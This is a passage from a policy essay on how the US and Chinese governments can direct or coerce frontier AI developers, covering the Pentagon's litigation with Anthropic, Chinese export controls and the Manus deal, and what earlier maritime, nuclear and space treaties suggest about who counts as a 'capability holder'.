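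Lin's explanation fits Hegseth's wider ban better, because a failed negotiation over military use gives no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorised that part of his order. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the section 4713 designation by itself, since the Pentagon could reasonably have wanted Claude out of its suppliers' military systems after the talks failed. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day and after the same dispute. He may have had both motives, in which case the result depends on whether he would have acted without the desire to retaliate.

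The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designations took effect. Section 4713 allows the government to delay notice in urgent cases, and the majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards. Lin found no urgency in the case before her. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although removing software safely from military systems takes time.

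Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in September. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives defence secretaries "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though congressional records show that lawmakers had other threats in mind. The request was still pending in mid-November.

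In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business from the wider ban. Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude or ordered Anthropic to change its terms.

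### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of its powers periodically. The Act lets a president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. A president can also decide how companies allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Someone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

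Other parts of the Act let the government pay for new production and demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report their largest training runs. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, although the company was already preparing to make them. Such an order works well when the government and the company agree on what the product is.

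Similarly, if an AI developer had too little computing power to serve all its customers, a president could use the Act to order it to serve the military first. The order would not require the developer to change its model.

Ordering Anthropic to supply Claude without its two restrictions would be more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the supplier doesn't supply the item ordered. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the military, so the terms were negotiable.

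If the government won, the order might achieve much of what the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic's only means of enforcing its restrictions on classified networks was its contract. Without those restrictions, the Pentagon could use its copy of Claude for any lawful task that the model did not refuse. But an order could not make Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and any refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model would remain.

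Removing those refusals could require retraining, and no court has decided whether the Act lets a president order that. Anthropic could argue that a retrained model is a new product it has never offered, and that choosing a model's values is a form of expression, which the First Amendment generally prevents the government from compelling. The government would say that it was ordering a tool for national defence and was not trying to make Anthropic express an opinion.

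The closest precedent is a 2016 case in which the FBI obtained a court order, under a different law, requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the courts settled the question.

Even if the government clearly won in court, it might not get the model the Pentagon wanted. The order would bind the company, but its researchers could resign. Those who stayed might do the work badly, and a judge would struggle to tell deliberate failure from a hard technical problem. Officials could test the result, but they would not learn from a failed test how to fix the model. The Act is therefore much better suited to obtaining an existing model than to making a developer build a different one.

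### Shares, votes and vetoes

A government that owned a developer could instruct it through its board and would have less need for contracts or emergency laws. The United States has usually bought into companies to rescue them. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes how the government took a majority stake in Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, in 1984. The government also took stakes in banks and General Motors during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and rights to buy airline shares during the pandemic. It generally planned to give up these stakes after each crisis.

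The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies that were not being rescued, including the chipmaker Intel in 2025. In the summer of 2026, politicians and executives proposed extending the practice to frontier AI. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give a public fund half of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers. The fund would make annual payments to every American.

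Sam Altman has offered the government a stake in OpenAI. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that he says he wants Americans to share in AI's future gains, and that he has suggested other AI companies do the same. It also raises less generous explanations, such as a wish to befriend Trump or win government contracts. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported in June that officials had made no decision and that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest.

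Wu asks which forms of ownership would spread AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. The two aims call for different arrangements, because non-voting shares would pay the public if the company did well but give officials no say over its models. An ordinary minority stake can give officials little more influence. The US government bought about a tenth of Intel, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

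A "golden share" gives its holder special rights, usually a veto, without a large investment. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and can use it to block decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model or the transfer of its weights to another country. This would give the government another way to stop the company, under clearer rules than it followed in June, but would not let it order the company to train a military model.

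Sanders's plan would go further. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* quotes his argument that the government would gain power through voting shares and "equal representation". Equal representation would give neither the government nor the company a majority, so either could block the other if its representatives stayed united. This might lead to deadlock over a dangerous release or a military contract. The essay shares Sanders's fear that AI is concentrating power among a few technology owners but rejects his remedy.

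Ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest, like the one it already has over chip sales to China. If it owned half of OpenAI, delaying an OpenAI model would reduce the value of its investment, and delaying an Anthropic model might increase it. Owning an equal share of every developer would remove the reason to favour one over another, but the government would still have a financial reason to let them all grow quickly.

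### What a seizure would transfer

Full nationalisation would give the government all the voting shares. The argument for it is that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the country uses technology that could matter in war. A single public owner could also slow all its developers at once, without the antitrust problem that competitors face when they agree to slow down.

The argument against public ownership is that a nationalised developer could no longer refuse the government. Amodei's refusal mattered in February because Hegseth could not replace him. If the government had owned Anthropic, the officials who wanted both restrictions removed could have chosen a chief executive who agreed with them. To reduce that danger, Congress could put an independent agency in charge, but it would have to protect the agency's leaders from dismissal by the president. Public ownership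 might also weaken the competition that has driven developers to improve their models.

The government would need legal authority to take a company against its will. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so taking a leading AI company would be extremely expensive for the government.

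If the government took Anthropic's shares, the company would remain the same legal entity, and most of its contracts would continue unless they let the other party leave after a change of owner. If the government took only the weights and equipment, the contracts would stay with Anthropic.

| What the company has | What the state could gain | What it might not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Working copies of current models | Copies held abroad, and improvements that rivals make later |
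| Offices and records | Code, training data and notes on past experiments | Knowledge that staff never wrote down |
| Rented computing power | Use of the chips while the rental contracts last | Ownership of the chips, and new contracts on good terms |
| Customer contracts | Income and a large base of users | Customers who are free to leave, especially foreign ones |
| Employment contracts | A claim to the work of those who stay | The staff who resign |

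A government that took Anthropic's shares would also inherit the company's debts and commitments, including the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised its cloud suppliers. Taking only the weights would avoid those bills, but the government would then have to find other machines to run the models. It could probably do that for military work, which needs far fewer chips than serving the public.

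Seizing Google's AI would be more complicated because DeepMind shares chips, staff and data centres with the rest of the company. Officials would have to separate DeepMind from search and advertising or take over those businesses too. OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to separate legally, but they depend more on other companies' hardware.

The American nuclear weapons programme suggests a less drastic approach. The government owns the weapons and the laboratories that design them, but contractors run the laboratories and employ most of the scientists. The government could similarly buy a copy of an AI developer's weights and pay the developer to keep improving them. Officials would control how the government's copy was used, but they would still have to agree terms with the company for each new model.

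## How the Chinese state controls its AI firms

In China, as in the United States, private companies build the leading AI models. The Chinese government has more ways to direct these companies than Washington does, and the companies have fewer ways to resist. Even so, the government has left most decisions about research and money to them.

### The builders and their owners

The Chinese developers closest to the frontier include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, ByteDance and MiniMax. The hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026), and Liang Wenfeng founded both companies.

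DeepSeek first took money from outside investors in June 2026, when it raised just over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. The state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion, about 2 per cent of the round and enough to buy roughly 0.3 per cent of a company worth $50 billion. The South China Morning Post notes earlier speculation that another state fund, which supports chipmakers, would lead the round.

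The Standard, citing The Information, reports that all investors except the state fund had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. Those investors have no votes and can't sell for five years. The state fund invested directly, which may give it rights that the others lack.

The state's stake has probably grown since then. DeepSeek raised another $15 billion in October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. DeepSeek has not revealed the details of that round.

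The other developers have mixed ownership. Alibaba, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, builds its own Qwen models and said in 2024 that it owned about 36 per cent of Moonshot. Later investors have probably diluted that stake. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and is also known as Z.AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from several city governments' funds. Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong.

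### Registration, party branches and small shares

China introduced registration rules for public chatbots in 2023, following earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts all three as China's most concrete AI regulations. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as subversion and discrimination. It then tests the chatbot on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

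Registration can hold up a launch for months. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when regulators cleared a first group of chatbots.

In April 2026, ten government agencies issued ethics rules for AI research, but Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the rules rely mainly on institutions reviewing their own work. China's legislature has included an AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026, though Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says there is no official draft.

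The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Its rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires employers to support the branch's activities. In state-owned companies, the party organisation has a formal leading role. In private companies, it has no comparable legal power over management, so its influence depends more on which managers are members and how much they fear regulators.

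In 2018, after regulators closed ByteDance's popular joke app for vulgar content, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen party work in the company. That dispute was about content, and there is little public evidence that party branches choose which models developers train.

The state can also hold a golden share in a company, as Washington does in US Steel. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director can't outvote the other two, but learns what the board is planning and can tell it what regulators will accept.

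### Chips, travel and Meta's purchase of Manus

Officials often give instructions about chips privately. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With no published rule, the companies had nothing formal to challenge.

Officials have had less success promoting Chinese chips. The same newspaper reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only to run the model.

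Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving the country if it decides their departure might harm national security or interests. In March 2026, officials called the two founders of the AI company Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China, according to Reuters sources cited by Quartz (2026).

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding, built largely on other companies' models. The company started in China and moved to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, opened a security review in January 2026.

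On 27 April 2026 the commission prohibited Meta's investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). The one-line notice cited "laws and regulations" without elaborating (Bloomberg Law, *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus*, 2026). Meta had said that the purchase complied fully with the law.

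In June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). Manus announced on 11 August that it was separating from Meta and warned that some users might lose data. By early September its founders had resumed running it as an independent company, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unclear. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent its largest shareholder.

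Manus remained within Beijing's reach after moving its headquarters to Singapore. The founders were Chinese citizens who went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and Meta had its own business interests in China.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump moved to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the list. Any sale that included TikTok's algorithm then needed Beijing's approval.

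On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) gives the commerce ministry's explanation. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI.

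*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that China's export rules would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the legal category for data most important to national security and the economy. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, whatever their size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the ban would also cover agents that serve national defence, core government work and key information infrastructure.

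For restricted models, the ministry's test is whether the technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it.

| What the company does | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through a website, app or API | No export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | No export licence |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | An automatic licence |
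| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | An automatic licence, if the risks are relatively controllable |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary licence |
| Exports a prohibited technology | Nothing would make this legal |

The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export. It also promises to make exports easier for cooperation among members of WAICO, the AI organisation that China proposed. But a foreign bank that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers would have to wait for Beijing's permission. Under China's existing rules, officials have up to 30 working days to decide on an application in principle, and another 15 to issue the licence once there is a contract.

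Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, under a temporary measure that lasts until the final rules take effect. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

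### What the draft means for open weights

The draft is milder than reports from the summer suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, and analysts on the Trivium China Podcast thought the talks could change how Chinese companies release those weights.

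The controls would not cover weights that are already public, including those of Kimi K3. New open-weight releases could continue, since the ministry says an automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they applied. The interim system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 4 November, 19 days after registration began. State media had named only DeepSeek and MiniMax as having registered, and K3.1 Pro may not contain any listed technology.

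Even if licences were granted automatically, officials would learn about a restricted model before the public could download it. The two ministries could later stop granting licences automatically, or move a technology from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The entry on finding software flaws could become especially important, because general-purpose models are getting better at finding them and officials might argue that a new open model contains the restricted technology.

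This approach is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models remotely. China would allow remote use but control the transfer of the models themselves. That makes some sense, because Beijing could later order a Chinese company to close its website to foreigners, but it could not recall weights already on foreigners' computers.

### Whether the firms are arms of the state

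In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it believes support China's military (CISTEC, *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the list discriminatory. Even if the Pentagon is right about military support, that would not show who runs the companies. Anthropic, for example, supplied the American military for well over a year and still refused some of its terms. Some American officials and commentators nonetheless treat Chinese AI companies as parts of the Chinese state.

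DeepSeek's funding is better evidence, and it mostly counts against the claim. The company's founder supplied nearly half the money in the first round and kept control, while the state fund contributed very little. Fortune reports that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term profit. There is no public sign that officials chose this priority, though it could suit Beijing too.

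It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company or the government decided to publish a model's weights, because both may want the release. DeepSeek and Moonshot gain foreign users and attention from researchers when they release a model, and the government says it wants to encourage open source.

Cases in which companies and the government wanted different things are more useful for judging how much control the state has. Manus's founders chose to move their company abroad and sell it to an American one, which a branch of the state would probably not have done, and the government then overruled them. Chinese companies also kept ordering Nvidia chips until officials told them to stop.

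Companies also influence the rules. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies took part in making China's AI regulations, though party leaders' worries about online content prompted the first ones. The commerce ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the October draft (Ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

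Chinese AI firms usually make their own decisions, but the state generally prevails in a serious disagreement. No leading Chinese developer is known to have refused a government demand as openly as Anthropic did in February 2026. Some may have refused in private, but foreigners would be unlikely to hear of it.

### China and the United States compared

The Chinese government sometimes acts more slowly than the US government. Anthropic's two models were offline within five hours of the US government's letter, whereas Beijing took four months to block the Manus deal, and the companies needed more than another three months to separate. But undoing a purchase takes longer than switching off a service, and Beijing can also act overnight. In November 2020, regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of his financial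 company, Ant Group.

The bigger difference is that Chinese companies have fewer ways to contest a government decision. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won part of its case, and Anthropic's customer Legion sued over the June order. Chinese companies can challenge some official decisions in court, such as fines and refused licences, but they can't sue to strike down a general rule, and the courts are under the party's leadership. China's foreign investment law also makes the result of a security review final, which left Meta with no obvious way to contest the Manus order in China.

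An American lawsuit can still come too late to help, as Legion's did. The US government has also been less open than China's in one respect. China's ministries published their draft export list for comment, while the White House showed its framework for reviewing frontier models only to selected companies.

The Chinese and US governments both depend on private companies for the skill to build frontier models. China has public institutions that train models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but its best models come from companies. Beijing barred the founders of Manus from leaving the country, and they went back to running the company after Beijing forced Meta to give it up. If Beijing took over a developer, a travel ban would also help it keep researchers in the country, whereas Anthropic's staff could resign and go abroad. Beijing would still need those researchers to do good work, and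 DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips suggests that official encouragement can't solve a hard technical problem.

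## How earlier treaties decided who counted as a holder

In both the United States and China, private companies build the frontier models and the government has authority over the companies. Diplomats dealt with similar splits in the twentieth century when they wrote rules for shipping, nuclear technology and spaceflight. The closest parallel is an International Court of Justice (ICJ) case about merchant ships.

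### Liberia, Panama and the "largest ship-owning nations"

By the late 1950s Liberia and Panama had two of the world's largest registered merchant fleets. Foreigners, many of them American or Greek, owned most of the ships and registered them there because taxes were low and the rules on crews were loose. A ship on the Liberian register flies the Liberian flag and is under Liberian jurisdiction, wherever its owner lives.

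The ICJ's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) is an advisory opinion on whether these fleets entitled the two countries to seats on that committee. The 14-member committee considered matters such as ship construction, collisions and dangerous cargoes for what is now the International Maritime Organization. Under Article 28(a) of the organisation's founding convention, an Assembly of all member states elected the committee from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety". At least eight members had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The remaining seats were for nations with other interests, such as supplying crews or carrying large numbers of passengers, and for major geographical areas.

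At the first election, in January 1959, the Assembly had a list ranking members' fleets by registered tonnage, copied from *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. Liberia was third and Panama eighth. The Assembly voted on the countries one at a time, in that order. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and elected the countries ranked ninth and tenth instead. A few days later it asked the Court whether the result complied with the convention.

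Liberia and Panama argued that the largest ship-owning nations were those with the most registered tonnage, and that the Assembly had to elect the top eight. The United States agreed, and its representative objected to excluding two countries that together had 15 per cent of the world's active fleet. American companies owned many of those ships, so the United States had its own interest in the result.

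The rival reading was beneficial ownership, which assigns a ship to the country whose nationals ultimately own it. Norway suggested calculating a country's total by taking the tonnage under its flag, subtracting what foreigners own, and adding what its nationals own under other flags. A country with 10 million tons on its register, 9 million of them foreign-owned, would count as owning 1 million if its nationals had no ships under other flags.

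Britain and the Netherlands wanted the Assembly to be free to judge who was a ship-owning nation "in a real and substantial sense". The British representative said that ships had "really to belong" to a country, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to maritime safety. But he opposed checking the nationality of shareholders, calling this "an unnecessarily complicated criterion". The Court later quoted that phrase in support of registered tonnage.

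### Why the Court chose registration

On 8 June 1960 the ICJ advised, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not followed the convention. The judges first considered whether the Assembly had any choice about the eight seats. Britain's side argued that it did, because the word "elected" usually implies a choice and because the convention required an important interest in maritime safety. The majority replied that "shall be" was mandatory, and that a country with one of the eight largest fleets necessarily had such an interest. It also reasoned that the guarantee of eight seats would be worthless if the Assembly could reject any country it liked.

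The drafting history supported the majority. The first drafts gave the largest ship-owning nations nine of 12 seats. After India objected to their dominance, the negotiators settled on at least eight of 14. Every draft since 1946 had used the word "selected" until "elected" replaced it in the last few days of drafting in March 1948, apparently without discussion. The majority therefore doubted that anyone had meant the change to give the Assembly a new power.

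To decide what "ship-owning" meant, the judges then looked at how the organisation measured fleets for other purposes. The convention could come into force only when 21 states had joined, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. Officials had counted registered tonnage for this, and nobody had asked who owned the ships. The Assembly also used registered tonnage as the main basis for members' financial contributions. Liberia would therefore have paid as one of the largest shipping nations even though the Assembly denied that it was one.

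Earlier treaties on safety at sea also commonly treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it. The majority added that registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application", whereas it would be hard to discover and measure the nationality of everyone with a stake in every merchant ship.

The ICJ also considered the committee's purpose. The committee could only recommend rules, so it needed the cooperation of states with jurisdiction over much of the world's tonnage to put them into effect. Without Liberia, it would have lacked the government with legal authority over the third-largest fleet on the list. The Court therefore used jurisdiction as its test. Shipping companies got no seats, but they helped determine which governments did by choosing where to register their ships.

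This last argument is convincing only if the state uses its authority. Liberia could impose safety rules on its ships, but owners who had come for its loose rules could move to another register if it tightened them. Britain's doubts about expertise were also reasonable, though the convention did not make expertise a condition for the eight seats.

Two of the five judges in the minority published their reasons. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, argued that the convention set two separate conditions. The Assembly could first decide which members had an important interest in maritime safety, and then had to choose the eight largest ship-owning nations among those. The French text supports this reading because it puts the conditions in separate sentences and says that at least eight "of these countries" must have the largest fleets. Klaestad thought the majority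 had made the first condition redundant. He took no position on whether "ship-owning" meant registration or ownership.

Moreno Quintana (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, also thought the Assembly had discretion, but he rejected registration as the measure of a fleet. He wanted a "genuine link" between a ship's owner and its flag, an idea from a 1958 convention on the high seas that was not yet in force. He thought a flag should represent a country's economic independence, not "the interests of third parties or companies". The majority, having settled on registered tonnage, had called the question of a genuine link irrelevant. Because Klaestad left the meaning of "ship-owning" open and three other judges published no reasons, the five votes against the opinion were not necessarily votes for beneficial ownership.

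The Assembly accepted the opinion and elected a new committee in 1961. The organisation has since opened the committee to all its members, so it no longer has to rank them by fleet.

### Atomic technology and uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. Under Article VI of the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board gives ten seats to the countries it considers "most advanced" in atomic technology. Producing source materials, chiefly uranium, counts towards this. If any of eight regions has none of those ten countries, the Board adds the most advanced country from that region. The full membership elects the other 22.

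This is mainly a test of building, and supply is one part of it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to show that suppliers originally had seats of their own. On the first Board, in 1957, two of the 23 seats were for uranium producers, and Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal took turns in them. Belgium, which then ruled the Congo and its uranium mines, had argued that without the producers "there would be no Agency". Egypt wanted countries to prove their superiority in atomic energy or nuclear materials if they claimed seats on that basis.

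An amendment abolished the producers' seats in 1973. Uranium still counted towards being "most advanced", but supplying it alone no longer earned a country a seat. In 1977 Niger, a large uranium producer, complained that it would be absurd if the regions with the main producers could not make themselves heard on the Board.

The agency has never agreed how to measure "most advanced". According to Mayhew, a working group in 1988 examined six ways of dividing the seats, including by nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. An expert group in the 1990s found a fair amount of support for a list of criteria but could not agree how to weight them.

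That leaves the decision to the outgoing Board, whose members have an interest in keeping their seats. In 1969 the United States observed that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". The Board can still admit an obvious newcomer quickly. When China joined in 1984, the Board unanimously backed an extra designated seat without discussion. China took the seat that year, six years before the necessary amendment came into force.

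Larger changes have been much harder to make. In 1999 members approved an amendment that would expand the Board to 43 seats, but two-thirds of them must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Members must also approve a list that assigns every state to a region, and Mayhew found that some governments consider even a draft too sensitive to discuss.

Only states can join the IAEA. A company's reactors and research can help its country qualify as "most advanced", but the company gets no vote. The IAEA Statute does protect companies in one respect, by forbidding staff to disclose "any industrial secret" they learn through their work.

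### A nuclear explosion before 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a much simpler test. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the test.

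The test is whether a state has built a device, and the explosion supplies the proof that Egypt had wanted from members of the IAEA Board. Nobody has to judge how advanced a country is. But because of the cutoff date, a state's legal status can differ from its actual capability. India exploded a device in 1974 and could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Having weapons on its territory does not qualify a state either. Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet arsenal in 1991, agreed to give it up and joined the treaty in 1994 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

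The five states must not transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each of them can block an amendment to the treaty, as can any other party that sits on the IAEA Board when the amendment is circulated. The Board's vague test of who is "most advanced" therefore has some influence over who can block changes to a separate treaty.

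The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to companies only through states. Contractors have helped to run American weapons laboratories since the 1940s, but the legal status of nuclear-weapon state belongs to the United States and not to them. For a state without that status, inspections must cover all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A private power company's reactor in such a state is open to inspection because the government joined the treaty, whether or not the company agreed.

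### Private activity in space

During negotiations over space law in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 treaty, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*. Companies may operate in space, but states bear "international responsibility" for national activities there, including private ones. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

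Article VI assigns responsibility by jurisdiction, so it doesn't require ranking countries by capability. The United States is responsible for SpaceX's activities in space even though SpaceX builds the rockets, and the company needs American licences to launch them. A state can also take on responsibility for technology it could not have built. New Zealand, for instance, licenses launches from its territory by Rocket Lab, an American company. Article VI does not define which state is the "appropriate" one when two or more have a claim, so governments have to settle that between themselves.

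Of the four rules, this one deals most directly with private operators, but it does not give seats to anyone.

| Rule | What counts | Kind of test | Effect on private operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime Safety Committee, as the Court read the convention | Registered tonnage | Jurisdiction | Their ships count towards the state where they register them |
| IAEA Board, designated seats | Advanced atomic technology, including uranium production | Building and supply | Their work can help their state qualify |
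| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Making and exploding a nuclear device before 1967 | Building | States must control them |
| Outer Space Treaty | Authority over a space activity | Jurisdiction | They need a state's authorisation and supervision |

### Where the analogies fail

Registered tonnage works as a measure because a ship can be in only one place and normally appears on one national register at a time. An AI model can be copied to thousands of places, and nobody knows where all the copies of an open-weight model are. Officials could assign a model to its developer's home country, but they still would not know who could run it.

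Chips are more like ships, because officials can count them. But there is no public equivalent of *Lloyd's Register* for chips, and counting them would revive the dispute of 1959, with the added complication that one company may own a chip that another rents in a third country.

Distance matters less for models than for ships. A ship has to enter a port to unload, where the government can inspect or detain it, but a model can serve Canadian customers from a server in Texas. Canadian officials could ban the service, but they would have no copy to inspect. Moving a company abroad is also less decisive than changing a ship's flag, since China could still block the sale of Manus after it moved to Singapore.

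AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test either. Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion with seismometers, whereas a developer can train a frontier model and keep it for internal use. Outsiders might see a large data centre and its electricity supply without learning what the chips were computing. Supervision based on the Outer Space Treaty would face the same problem. A rocket needs a launch site and radar can track it, but government reviewers of AI models depend heavily on what developers show them.

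The speed of AI progress makes a fixed list especially unsuitable. A bomb built in 1945 could still destroy a city today, so the five states on the 1967 list have not lost the capability that put them there. But an open-weight model overtook Fable 5 on a general index within five months. A list of AI builders fixed at a cut-off date would soon include some that had fallen behind and leave out others that had overtaken them. Regular reassessment, as on the IAEA Board, would help, but even a yearly review could miss changes that happen within five months.

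## Builder or coercive controller: the definitions compared

Even a rule-setting body that reviewed its membership every few months would have to choose among four possible definitions of "capability holder".

| Definition | Who holds the capability |
|---|---|
| Builder | An organisation that can produce the next frontier model |
| Controller | A state that can stop a builder or compel it to act |
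| Either | Every builder and every coercive controller, each in its own right |
| Joint | A builder together with a state that has power over it, with neither counting alone |

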